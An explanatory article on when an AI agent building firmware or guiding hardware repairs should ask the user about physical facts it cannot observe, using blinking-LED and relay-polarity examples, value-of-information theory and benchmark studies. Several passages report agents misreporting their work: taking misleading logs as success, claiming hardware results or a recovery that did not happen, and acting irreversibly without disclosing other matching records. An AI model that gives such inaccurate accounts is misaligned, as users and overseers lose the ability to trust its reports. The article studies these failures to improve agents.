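# When an agent should ask the user about physical facts it cannot observe

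## When the user is the only one who can see what a device does

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. It can write firmware (the program inside a device), guide a person through a repair or direct a robot. In each of these jobs it deals with a physical object through text, and some facts don't appear in that text, such as whether a light came on, a pump is running or a plug is fully in its socket. The person beside the device can often tell at a glance. But asking takes their time, and people misread what they see, so the agent has to decide when a question is worth asking and what to do when it isn't.

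Espressif's *AI agent coding for ESP-IDF workshop*, a course published in July 2026 on using coding agents with the chip maker's development software, includes an example in which a program should make the light on a small circuit board blink. The build succeeds, and so does the flash, which copies the program into the chip's memory. The log that the running program sends back to the computer alternates between LED ON and LED OFF every 500 milliseconds, but the light stays dark.

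### What a build, a flash and a log line prove

Firmware can compile and still do the wrong thing. In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had eight language models write firmware for 598 tasks with compiler messages as their only feedback, then ran the results on emulated chips connected to simulated sensors, buttons and displays. The code compiled in 99.7% of runs, but 19.9% of the programs that compiled failed the hardware checks. The emulation seems a fair stand-in for real boards, since 59 of 60 sampled programs behaved the same way on physical hardware.

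According to Espressif's *Advanced Commands* page, its flashing tool compares an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of the data, after every write. A match confirms that the right bytes arrived, but the check doesn't detect mistakes in the program itself.

A log line reading LED ON proves only that the program reached the instruction that prints it, though of the three pieces of evidence, the log is the easiest to mistake for a description of the light. In the exercise that goes with the lecture, Espressif has students create the fault themselves by deleting one line from a working program. The light on this board is addressable, so the program first sets a colour in the chip's memory and then sends it to the light in a separate step. Espressif's *API Reference* lists the second step as a separate function, `led_strip_refresh`, and notes that colours reach the light only after a call to it. Without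 that call, the program still builds, changes colours in memory and prints ON and OFF, but nothing reaches the light. The same three pieces of evidence could appear if the light were burnt out.

In this exercise the agent could have found the cause by reading the code, but the build, the flash and the log gave it no reason to look. The search starts when the student, the only one who can see the light, reports that it is dark. Espressif has students write down the build result, the flash result, the log and the state of the physical light as four separate facts, and the exercise ends only when a person confirms that the light blinks.

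A log can also look right when the firmware is wrong. In one EmbedGym task, the firmware had to alternate an optical sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent wrote a wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and the log showed an ultraviolet reading of zero. A working sensor would also read zero indoors, and the agent took the reading as a sign that its code worked. Across all runs, access to the log raised the share of correct firmware only from 79.9% to 80.8%. Zhao and colleagues also checked two acceptance tests from earlier research, one that passes firmware if it compiles and one that relies on messages the firmware prints about itself. Depending on the chip, 25% to 39% of programs that passed these tests failed on the simulated hardware.

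At present, a person usually observes what the model cannot. *LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the development of low-power radio devices. An engineer watches a spectrum analyser to see whether a signal appears, probes a pin to check its timing, measures the power draw, and then tells the developer or the language model what to fix. Code with a timer that is off by half a percent compiles and runs without an error, but the receiver rejects every packet. The model cannot tell that anything is wrong because it has only its code and the text from its tools.

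### The agent's problem in terms of decisions

A *hidden state* is a fact about the device that affects which action is best but that the agent's tools do not show. If the agent cannot see a pump, whether the pump is running may be a hidden state, but the colour of its casing is not, because the colour does not affect what the agent should do next. An *observation* is any evidence about the hidden state, such as a log line, a meter reading or a user's report.

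*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, defines an agent's *belief* as the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and every control input it has carried out. Control inputs are included because they are evidence too, so an agent that has just cut the power to a motor has good reason to think the motor is stopping, even before anyone looks. The survey also warns that a door that looks closed may not have latched, and that a system that checks for latching should be able to return "unknown" when it doesn't have enough evidence to tell. An agent that reads LED ON and concludes that the light is on makes the same mistake as a robot that sees a closed door and records it as latched.

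A *query* is a request that the user look at, listen to, touch or measure something and report the result. The *query cost* is the user's time, effort and annoyance, the delay to the work, and sometimes physical risk. It is low for reading a label on the bench and much higher for opening the housing of a machine that runs on mains voltage.

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states the world may be in and a set of actions, each of which may change the state, with some uncertainty about the result. Each action brings a reward, which may be negative, and is followed by an observation whose probability depends on the state. Because the agent never sees the state itself, it has to choose actions based on its belief about the state, which it revises after every observation.

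*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that fetches the user's mail and has an action called "checkmail". The action doesn't change the world. It only produces an observation, which can be wrong because the sensor sometimes misses mail that is there and sometimes reports mail that isn't. If the robot is in the wrong room, the sensor always reports no mail. A query to the user works the same way. It changes only the agent's belief in the model, and the agent incurs a penalty for asking. Whether the query is worth that penalty depends on the value of information, meaning how much better the agent's best action is likely to turn out if it has the answer.

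Real requests often combine a change to the device with an observation, as in "Unplug the fan and tell me whether the noise stops." Research on automated fault diagnosis has addressed such cases since the 1990s. In *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, Breese and Heckerman (2013) analyse three options for a troubleshooter: observe the device as it stands, repair a component and observe what happens, or change the configuration and observe what happens. When the device changes between observations, the troubleshooter has to keep track of which earlier findings still hold. An agent that asks someone to unplug a fan therefore has to account for both what it learned and the fact that the fan is now off.

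### Wishes, records and physical facts

Most questions that agents ask users have nothing to do with the physical world. An agent may not know what the user wants, such as whether a light should blink fast or slowly. It may not know something it could learn from a document or a tool, such as which pin of the chip controls the light. Or it may not know a physical fact, such as whether the light is on. This section is about physical facts that the agent has no tool to check.

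The user is the authority on what they want. If they answer that they want a slow blink, then a slow blink is correct, unless they misspoke or change their mind. Much of the research on when language models should ask for clarification is about what users want. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* that several well-known benchmarks place the ambiguity in the request.

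Zhao and colleagues' own work is about records. In one of their tasks, a user tells the agent to delete a folder and adds that it is empty, but the folder's entry, which the agent can check, shows one item inside. Agents acted in 95% of runs when such claims were true but in only 28% when a count in the record contradicted the user, and the newest models tested never acted on a false claim. Zhao and colleagues sensibly conclude that an agent should look the fact up when a read-only call can settle it and ask the user when none can.

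When an agent's tools cannot observe a physical fact, the agent has no record to check. The same researchers prove that if everything an agent can read would look the same in two situations, it is equally likely to go ahead without asking in both, however capable it is. They had customer and reservation records in mind, but the result holds whenever the readings match, so it also applies to the dark light. If the log is the same whether or not the light works, the agent cannot find out by rereading it more carefully.

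Records and physical facts can be hard to separate, because documents describe what a part should do, which may differ from what the installed part does. In the EmbedGym tests, the emulator and the real board disagreed once. The emulator followed the datasheet of a compass chip that freezes its output until the program has read all three axes, so a program that read only two failed in emulation. The same program appeared to work on the physical board, because the board carried a compatible copy of the chip that lacks the freeze. The datasheet was right about the chip it described, but it could not show which chip was on the board.

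An agent can take the user's answer as final when it has asked what the user wants. When it has asked about a physical fact, such as whether a light is on, it should treat the answer as one more observation, which may be wrong. The user may look at the wrong light and report "dark" whatever the right one is doing, confuse a power indicator with a status indicator, or answer from memory. Some questions mix wishes and facts without anyone noticing. "Should the pump be on?" could be about what the user wants or about what the pump is supposed to be doing now, and a plain "yes" leaves open whether it is running.

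Several research traditions have worked on parts of the problem, mostly separately. The oldest setting is fault-finding by telephone, where an expert who cannot see the machine diagnoses it through a caller who can. O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues, in *Representations Can be Good Enough*, studied a call centre for office devices and traced misunderstandings partly to the lack of shared access to the device between operator and caller. Active learning, a branch of machine learning, asks which example a person should label next when labels are hard to obtain. Robotics researchers have built robots that ask people nearby for help with things the robot cannot see or do. The newest work concerns language-model agents and has so far dealt far more with unclear requests and with records than with physical devices.

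### A pump behind a relay board

The later calculations use the example of a user who wants firmware that runs a water pump on a schedule. The microcontroller, the small chip that runs the firmware, cannot power a pump directly, so one of its pins leads to a relay board. A relay is a switch that a weak electrical signal can operate, and this one connects the pump to its power supply. The agent knows which pin leads to the board but not whether setting it high or low switches the relay on.

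Engineers call a device active-high if a high signal turns it on and active-low if a low signal does, and both kinds are common. A four-relay board from Keyestudio is active-high. The board in *2 Channel Relay Module*, a tutorial page for an Arduino starter kit, is active-low because its relays switch when the input falls below about 2 volts. If the user can name either of these models, the agent can look up which kind it is. But Mantech's *30A RELAY BOARD 1-CH 12VDC* can work either way, depending on the position of a jumper, a small removable connector on the board. The agent can learn from the datasheet that the jumper exists, but a person has to look at the user's board to see where it is set.

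A relay has two kinds of output contact, and the choice between them could reverse the result a second time. For simplicity, this example assumes the user has connected the pump to the "normally open" contacts, so the pump has power exactly when the relay is on. That leaves two possible hidden states and two settings of the pin.

| | Board is active-high | Board is active-low |
|---|---|---|
| Pin high | Pump runs | Pump is off |
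| Pin low | Pump is off | Pump runs |

If the agent guesses a pin's polarity wrong, the user's pump will run when it should be off and stop when it should be running, and the agent's tools will not reveal the error. The Linux kernel documentation's *GPIO Interfaces* page describes how a programmer can declare once whether a pin is active-high or active-low, so that the rest of the code deals only in "on" and "off". A wrong declaration therefore reverses every command, while the log still prints "pump on" at the scheduled times. Some chips let the firmware read an output pin back, but that returns only the level on the pin, which the agent already knew. Reversed thresholds or reversed pin polarity accounted for a third of 309 faults that agents in the EmbedGym tests fixed once they could operate the simulated hardware.

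The user can easily find out the same fact. The agent can set the pin high and ask whether the pump is running. Setting the pin is an ordinary action that may start the pump, and the question is the query. If the pump is connected and has power, the agent can tell from an accurate answer which column of the table applies.

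## Checking whether the agent can find out for itself

Before an agent asks the user about a physical fact, it should make sure that it cannot find out for itself. It first lists the claims its next action relies on and marks each one as shown true, shown false or open, based on the evidence it already has. It then tries to settle the open claims in every way that doesn't change the device, such as reading the code, a datasheet, a log or a register (a small store inside a chip that holds a setting or a measurement). If a claim is still open after that, the agent needs the user to check it.

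Suppose the agent in the pump example is about to install firmware that sets the pin high whenever the pump should run. Its list might look like this:

| Claim behind the action | What the agent can read | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The program sets up the pin as an output | The code and the pin's register | Shown true |
| The chip's clock has the right time | The clock, which reads 1 January 1970 | Shown false |
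| A high signal turns the relay on | Nothing, unless a file names the board | Open |
| The pump has power | Nothing | Open |

The agent can correct the clock itself. It should search for the relay's polarity before asking about it, because a parts list in the project folder may name the board, and an older program that ran the pump correctly would contain the right setting. If the search finds nothing, the agent can set the pin high and ask whether the pump is running. A "yes" settles both open claims, but a "no" settles neither, because a pump without power stays off whatever the relay does.

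The procedure does not catch a claim the agent never lists. An agent that doesn't think of polarity won't mark it as open, just as nothing prompted the agent whose light was dark to look for the missing step in its code.

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps such marks permanently. It designs, prints and tests circuit boards with a robot arm and desktop machines. Every fact in its records has a label for its origin, such as a measurement, a vendor's manual or an assumption, and the safety rules forbid any motion that depends on an assumed value. The program that judges a finished board returns "cannot evaluate" if the measurements don't cover a frequency it needs.

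### The look-or-ask standard

In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao and colleagues give an exact rule for when an agent may act. They define the agent's evidence, σ, as the set of states of the world that could have produced everything it has observed. A claim, φ, is the set of states in which it holds. The evidence shows the claim true if σ lies entirely inside φ, and false if the two sets have no state in common. Otherwise the claim is open. They call an action "licensed" if every claim behind it meets at least one of three conditions:

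- **Settled:** the evidence shows that the claim is true.
- **Resolved:** the agent put the claim to the user as an open question, and the user either decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the claim while the action could still be undone.

A user's passing remark does not resolve a claim, because the agent has to raise the claim as an open question. Agents treat such remarks unevenly. A false "It is empty" about a folder made them less likely to go ahead. But when users added a false "There is only one" to a request about one of two matching records, agents went ahead in 78% of runs, up from 65%, even though the search results showed two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents check claims about the record they are about to change and trust claims about other records. A user who mentions that the relay board is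 "the normal kind" may therefore make the agent more confident without settling which kind it is.

Whether it is enough for the agent to disclose its doubt depends on what the action does in the physical world. The agent can replace faulty firmware, but that won't undo a spill the firmware has already caused. If the agent is about to test the pump for two seconds with the hose in a bucket, telling the user about the doubt first would be enough. Telling the user after the pump has run all night would not be.

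The standard is harder to meet with devices than with databases. A search that lists every match can show that there is only one, whereas a meter reading of zero fits both a stopped pump and a broken meter. If the standard is applied strictly, a physical reading almost never settles a claim, so an agent has to treat a claim as settled when the remaining doubt is too small to change what it should do. The rule also ignores the probability of a problem and the downsides of each option, so it requires the agent to look or ask even when a problem is very unlikely. It identifies claims the agent might need to ask about, but doesn't determine whether asking is worth the user's time.

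### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the agent in the pump example can read its own code, the log and the pin's level, and no file names the board. Everything it reads is the same whether the board is active-high or active-low. Zhao and colleagues call two such possible worlds observationally equivalent, which means that whatever the agent has read so far, any further read it is allowed to make has the same probability of each result in both worlds.

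An agent is then equally likely to act without asking in both worlds. This result, their Proposition A.1, holds for any policy, meaning everything that determines the agent's next move, including the model, the prompt and any added checks. The proof goes move by move. At the start the agent has read nothing, so it chooses its first move with the same probabilities in both worlds. If that move is a read, the result has the same distribution in both, so the transcript after one move does too. The same holds for every later move until the agent acts or asks.

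The argument also covers which action the agent takes. Let *h* be the probability that it installs, without asking, firmware that treats a high signal as "on", and let *l* be the probability that it installs the opposite without asking. Both are the same in the two worlds. The agent is wrong with probability *h* on an active-low board and with probability *l* on an active-high one, so the two error rates add up to the probability that it acts without asking. For an agent that never asks and always installs something, they add up to 100%. If it always assumes active-high, for example, it is wrong on every active-low board. Knowing which kind is more common helps it choose a guess but doesn't help users who have the other kind.

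In practice, the two worlds may differ slightly in what the agent can read. By Proposition A.1, the agent's probability of acting can then differ between them by at most the total variation distance between the transcripts, which is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of transcripts. For example, the firmware already on the chip may set the pin high at every start. On an active-high board, this turns on the pump, which may occasionally pull the supply voltage down so far that the chip restarts and logs it. If this happens in 10% of starts with an active-high board and never with an active-low one, the probability that an agent acts after reading the log of a single start can differ between the boards by at most 10 percentage points. With the logs of fifty independent starts, however, the agent would find at least one such restart on an active-high board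 more than 99% of the time.

Proposition A.2 covers checks that a developer adds, such as a warning in the prompt or a second model that reviews each action. In two equivalent worlds, a check reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount. A warning about relay polarity may make the agent ask more often, but it will ask just as often when its guess would have been right as when it would have been wrong. To tell the boards apart before asking, the agent needs a read that it didn't already have.

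### What agents did when a search hid a record

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 16 task templates, including a request to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action. The researchers varied how many records matched the description and what the search returned. They ran 36 earlier agents 80 times in each condition, five times per template. They tested three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, only in selected conditions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agents took the irreversible action.

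| Matching records and search result | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record, listed | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two records, only the first shown | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two records, the first shown with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two records, the first shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two records, both listed | 20% | 0% |

When the search showed only the first of two records, both groups acted about as often as they did with one record, as the bound predicts. Instructing the agents to stop and ask if several records fit did not help them distinguish the two cases. The instruction lowered the rate of acting on a single record by more than 20 points for 23 of the 36 earlier agents, but with this search every agent's rate of acting differed by at most 9 points between one record and two.

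The count indicated that something was missing, and one more call would have shown agents the other record. Most of the earlier agents made that call in fewer than half of their runs. The newest models made it every time and then never acted. More reasoning had a similar effect on one older model. When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%.

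Given only a note that other records might match, the newest models held back almost as often when there was one record as when there were several. The standard supports holding back here, because no read could show whether other records matched, but the user gets a needless question whenever there is only one.

Agents did not reliably tell the user when another record also matched. In a separate test, 13 earlier agents could take an action that they could undo. Twelve of them acted when the search counted two matching records, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

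All of these tasks involve records rather than devices. A datasheet that mentions a jumper is like the count, because the agent can learn from it that there is something to look at. The log of the dark light is more like the search that shows only the first match, because it looks complete. If the pattern also holds for hardware, the newest models would ask about the jumper but fail to ask about the light.

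### Instruments that take the user's place

Connecting an instrument is one way to give an agent a new reading. In the pump example, the program runs an instruction, the pin changes level, the relay closes, current flows through the motor, and water moves. An instrument detects one of these steps, and the agent can only infer the later ones.

An agent can check the early steps with software tools. In Bitcraze's *Embedded development with AI agents*, an engineer at the drone maker describes having become a "manual tester" who copied logs and described the device's behaviour to a coding agent. The engineer's solution was a command-line tool that lets the agent install firmware on the company's small Crazyflie drone, restart it, read its debug messages, read and change its parameters, and stream the values of internal variables. In the example task, the agent adds a variable that reports free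 memory, installs the new firmware and checks that the variable appears. It can verify this because the information is inside the chip. The engineer also expects the tool to be enough to get a new sensor board working, which is plausible because a sensor's output arrives as numbers. But the tool would not show the agent whether a newly added light had come on.

A log is an even weaker check, because the agent writes the messages itself. In *AutoEmbed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs full of debug messages, install them on real boards and judge the result from those messages. They report that the system completed 86.5% of 355 tasks covering 71 hardware modules. In their worked example, a light should come on above 30 °C, but the faulty program sets its pin low at that point. The log printed in the paper reads "LED turned OFF", which reveals the fault, but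 the code printed beside it would have logged "LED turned ON", so a checker that read the real output would have accepted the program. On the EmbedGym tasks, AutoEmbed passed 67% to 82%, depending on the model, while an agent that could operate the simulated hardware passed 90% to 99% with the same models.

Reading a register back confirms that a chip or an instrument stored a setting, but not that the setting had the intended effect. The JARVIS agent reads back two settings of its oscilloscope, an instrument that plots voltage over time, and refuses to measure if they differ from its records. One is the attenuation, the factor by which the probe is supposed to reduce the voltage. On many probes a person selects that factor with a small switch, and the read-back can't show the switch's position. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the same signals with a second instrument, so that a wrong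 factor would make the two readings disagree. The test board was also known to be a filter that cannot amplify, so if the output is clearly stronger than the input, the agent stops the test and treats it as a fault in the board or the wiring. In its first full run, the system built and tested a working board in 2 hours 39 minutes, while a person stood at the emergency stop but touched nothing.

An agent can check more for itself when it has instruments on the pins and the power supply. Shah and colleagues gave six models four radio tasks on real hardware. With their LoopHIL system, which packages the instruments as tools and adds expert notes and automatic checks, the models completed 19 of 24 runs, compared with 13 of 24 without it. On the hardest task, they completed five of six runs with LoopHIL and one of six without it. The hardware was attached in both conditions, so the gain came from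 the system around it. The effect of adding a logic analyser, which records when a pin switches between high and low, also depended on that system. After one was added, completion of one task rose from 67% to 83% with LoopHIL and fell from 50% to 33% without it, though each figure rests on only six runs. One agent saw that the chip's processor was not running and blamed the wiring. Smaller models also reported results that the hardware did not support, in seven runs without LoopHIL and four with it.

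LoopHIL's own checks could also miss a failure. The laboratory radio that checked the signal tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial receiver that had to accept it, so an agent could pass every check and still send packets that the receiver rejected. The user cares whether the receiver accepts the packets, just as the pump's user cares about the water rather than the current in the cable.

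Testing a sensor sometimes requires giving it something to measure. In *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models For Embedded System Development and Debugging*, Englhardt, Li and colleagues (2023) paired each sensor with an actuator, a part that produces light or movement. A light blinked at a light sensor in a closed box, a motor moved a screen in front of a distance sensor, and another motor turned a motion sensor to three angles. They compared the readings with those from an identical sensor running code written by a human programmer. They ran 450 trials, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three models. GPT-3.5's programs for the motion sensor all compiled, but none gave valid readings. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because a program that merely prints plausible numbers will not track unpredictable movement.

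In the EmbedGym tests, current models gained much more from controlling the inputs themselves than from reading the log. Zhao and colleagues found that the log alone barely helped, because it moved 7.1% of tasks from failing to passing but 6.1% from passing to failing. When agents could also press simulated buttons, change sensor values and inspect the state of each part, the pass rate reached 89.1%, about nine points higher than with compiler messages alone, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 98.2%. Of the remaining failures, 43.1% happened because the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test output. An emulator also can't determine the polarity of the user's relay board, because someone has to configure it to imitate a particular kind of board, and the agent doesn't know which kind the user has.

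A camera comes closest to replacing the user's eyes. *Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in simulated tasks could not see when LEGO bricks were a few millimetres out of place, even from several angles. In one case, Claude Opus 5 said it had recovered from an accident although the supporting bricks had moved by about 7 centimetres. When a model had to identify a partly hidden object, it did not take more views when more of the object was hidden. A camera may be good enough to show whether a light is on, but the model may miss a plug that is only a few millimetres out of its socket.

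An agent can read less information from small devices. Morabito and Wu (2026), in *Autopilots Need Parachutes*, used language models to install machine-learning programs on a range of devices. They succeeded less often on microcontrollers, where debugging feedback is scarce, than on small computers with an operating system. They want people to step in only when the automatic process cannot recover, which works if the failure is visible. They also warn of silent failures, in which a program looks correct but does not work.

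An added sensor can itself be miswired, and the agent may have no way to notice. Suppose the user fits a flow switch that reports whether water is moving. The agent assumes that the relay board and the switch are both active-high, but both are active-low. When the agent sets the pin high, the pump turns off. The switch sends a high signal because no water is moving, and the agent concludes that the pump is running. Every test passes, whether the pin is high or low, because the readings are the same as they would be if both parts were active-high. A sensor that measures how much current the pump draws avoids this problem, because a running pump cannot draw zero current. But if it reads zero at both pin settings, the pump may be unplugged or the sensor may be on the wrong wire, and the agent has to ask the user.

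Tests that the agent writes can repeat its mistakes. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the agent writes both the firmware and the tests from a plain-text description. An agent that gets the polarity wrong in the firmware may well get it wrong in the tests too. When Zhao and colleagues built the simulated parts for EmbedGym, they guarded against this by having a separate agent write the tests without seeing the code.

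### When a sensor is worth fitting

A sensor costs the user time once, while a query costs time at every look. Let *f* be the minutes it takes to fit the sensor, *k* the number of queries needed to check that it is wired correctly, *q* the minutes per query, and *r* the user's minutes per sensor reading, for upkeep. If *q* is greater than *r*, the sensor saves the user time once the number of looks exceeds

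(*f* + *kq*) / (*q* − *r*).

For example, fitting a current sensor to the pump might take the user 15 minutes, and checking it might take two queries. If a query takes one minute and readings take none of the user's time, the sensor breaks even after 17 readings. In the EmbedGym tests, agents that could operate the simulated hardware spent an average of 3.9 steps per task running simulations. If each of those steps would otherwise have needed a query, the sensor would break even during the fifth task.

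Queries often take longer than a minute. Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 2.6 minutes for a person to wire up a circuit, install the firmware and confirm that it behaved as specified. At 2.6 minutes per query, the sensor starts saving time overall at the eighth query, or after about two tasks.

Only facts that change should count towards the total. The relay board's polarity stays the same until someone moves a jumper or replaces the board, so one correct answer is enough and a sensor just to check it would be wasteful. Whether the pump is running can change with every firmware version, and a schedule may start it at three in the morning when nobody is there to check. The calculation also leaves out risk. If the pump runs on mains voltage, fitting a sensor to its supply cable is a job for an electrician, while the user can listen for the motor from across the room.

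## Deciding whether to ask, guess or build for every case

Suppose the agent in the pump example has read everything it can without finding out which relay board the user has, but it still has to produce firmware. It can ask the user, guess that the board is the more likely kind, or write firmware that works on both kinds. It can also postpone the choice and do work that will be useful whatever the answer, such as correcting the clock, writing the schedule and compiling one version of the firmware for each kind of board.

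To design around an unknown fact, the agent can sometimes write one program that works in every hidden state. Otherwise, the firmware may detect the state itself or read it from a setting the user can edit. The agent can also choose a safe default, such as telling the user to leave the pump unplugged until someone has checked the board. The safe default depends on the job, because leaving a pump off is harmless if it waters plants but not if it keeps a cellar dry.

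### Plans that work without looking

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions, distinguish two kinds of plan for dealing with a hidden state. A *conformant plan* is a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state the world might be in, without observing anything along the way. A *contingent plan*, also called a conditional plan, includes observations to find out the state, and the actions after each one depend on its result.

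*Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti and Roveri, 2011) illustrates conformant planning with a bomb in one of two packages. Dunking the right package in a toilet disarms the bomb, but any dunking may clog the toilet, and a clogged toilet cannot take a package. The goal is a disarmed bomb and a clear toilet. At the start, the planner has no information about which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged. The solution is to flush, dunk the first package, flush, dunk the second, and flush again. It needs no observation because flushing clears the toilet whether or not it was clogged. The first flush therefore reduces the possible states from four to two.

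An agent that writes firmware can often do the same. Cimatti and Roveri give the example of a microprocessor at power-up, whose state is unknown and can't be observed. Firmware can set every register it relies on, so their earlier contents don't matter. A printer that has lost track of its print head can drive the head towards one end for longer than the full journey takes, so the head ends up there wherever it started.

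Some problems have no conformant plan. In *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws*, Tu, Son and Baral describe a security robot that has to make sure a window is locked. The robot knows the window is shut but not whether it is locked, and flipping the lock locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one. Any fixed number of flips leaves the window unlocked for one of the two possible starting states. The contingent plan is to check whether the window is locked and flip the lock only if it isn't.

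The relay board is like the window. Any sequence of pin levels that produces the right schedule on an active-high board produces the opposite schedule on an active-low one. One program can work for both boards only if the pump has to run half the time, as a pond circulation pump might. The agent could alternate half an hour high with half an hour low, and the pump would run for 12 hours a day on either board. But if the user wants ten minutes of watering a day, a program written for one board would water for 23 hours and 50 minutes on the other. The agent then needs either different hardware or an observation from a sensor or the user.

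Cimatti and Roveri also rule out "reckless" plans, which take an action without a guarantee that its preconditions hold. Their example is starting to fix an electrical device without being sure that it has no power. If an agent guiding a repair tells the user to switch off the supply first, someone still has to check that the device has no power. The instruction works whether the supply was on or off, but the user may turn off the wrong switch.

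### What designing around costs

Suppose the user has a current sensor on the pump's supply cable. At start-up, the firmware could set the pin high for a second, then low for a second, and keep whichever level made the pump draw current. This is a contingent plan in which the observation happens while the program runs. The agent has to write code to read the sensor, choose the current that counts as "running", and decide what happens if the reading is zero at both levels. The pump also runs briefly every time the device restarts, whether or not the hose is in place.

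The user owns only one relay board, so half of this code has no use on their device, and the agent can't test it there. A mistake in the active-low branch would stay hidden until someone replaced the board, perhaps years later. The problem gets much worse with several unknown facts, because three yes-or-no facts give eight possible devices and ten give 1,024.

Planning researchers face the same growth. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) notes that contingent plans covering every possible observation can be too large for practical problems. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) notes that conformant plans, which use no observations, are hard just to verify, even when their length is restricted. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) studies a compromise, the best plan with at most *k* branch points.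 In firmware, that would mean branching on the one or two facts that matter most and finding out the rest in some other way.

A design that works in every state may also work less well in the state the user actually has. If the agent doesn't know whether the power supply can deliver 1 amp or 3, it can limit the pump to 1 amp. That protects the smaller supply, but a user with the larger one has a slow pump for as long as the firmware stays in use.

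If the agent turns the unknown fact into a setting, it still has to choose an initial value. For example, it might write `RELAY_ACTIVE_HIGH = true` near the top of a plant-watering program, with a comment telling the user to change it if necessary. Until someone does, the program behaves exactly as if the agent had guessed. The user discovers that the setting matters when the plants are dry or the floor is wet. Even then, they have to work out that the setting is the cause, because a wrong clock would also make the pump run at the wrong times. The setting makes a wrong guess quicker to fix, but it doesn't make one less likely or reduce the damage done before someone notices.

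The agent could instead leave the setting blank and have the firmware keep the pump off until the user fills it in. This is safer, but the agent is still asking the user, through a configuration file that may be harder to understand than a message. A setting is more useful when the same firmware will run on many devices with different boards, because no single answer would be right for all of them.

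### The value of an answer

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use an existing theory to decide when a language-model agent should ask its user a question. They credit the theory to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* (1966). With this theory, guessing, designing around the unknown fact and asking can all be compared on the same scale.

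Let *b*(*s*) be the probability the agent gives to hidden state *s*, and let *U*(*s*, *a*) be the utility of action *a* in that state, meaning how good the result would be. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of Σ *b*(*s*) *U*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the hidden states. If the agent makes a query *q* and the user gives answer *y*, the agent's belief changes to *b_y* and the best it can expect becomes *V*(*b_y*). The agent doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, so it weights each one by its probability *P*(*y*). The value of information is the expected improvement:

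VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) *V*(*b_y*) − *V*(*b*).

The agent should ask a question *q* when its value of information, VoI(*q*), is greater than the query cost. If several questions pass this test, the agent should ask the one whose VoI exceeds its query cost by the most.

The value of information is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it was going to do anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) set out the proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The agent's updated beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal its original belief, so any fixed action has the same expected utility before and after asking. Choosing the best action for each answer can raise that utility but never lower it. The proof assumes that the agent updates its belief correctly and that the question changes nothing except what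 the agent knows. The second assumption fails when the request also changes the device, as with the unplugged fan.

If the same action is best whatever the user answers, the value of asking is zero, however unsure the agent is. Boutilier and colleagues point out that information is valuable to a planner because different conditions may call for different actions. If an agent would install the same firmware whether or not the pump's casing is warm, it has no reason to ask the user about the casing.

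An agent may gain nothing by learning a fact, even one that greatly affects the outcome. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts that the agent's records lack. In one task, the agent chooses a blend of sweets. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend is best at both prices, so learning the true price has no value. The true price of maltose changes which blend is best, so the agent can gain by asking about it.

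Current models are not good at telling facts that would change the best plan from facts that wouldn't. Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that mattered with similar-sounding ones that didn't. In a task about door-to-door rides, for example, one vehicle's early return deadline changed the best plan, but a similar deadline for the other vehicle didn't. Before submitting a first plan, three models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the similar-sounding ones. These figures exclude a fourth model, which asked almost nothing. On the largest group of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

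An agent that tries to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible can waste questions in the same way. In the pump example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the relay board is active-high. A reliable answer about its polarity gives the agent 0.88 bits of information. If the pump is equally likely to be in the left or the right socket, asking which one gives a full bit, but the answer doesn't help the agent write the firmware.

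Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on ambiguous questions from simulated users. With Llama 3.1 8B, an agent that estimated the value of information reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. A version that sought information for its own sake asked up to 9 and stayed just below 0.54. The answers were only slightly better, so the main benefit was fewer questions for the user. These experiments concern what users want, but the same formula applies to physical facts.

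### The pump in cost units

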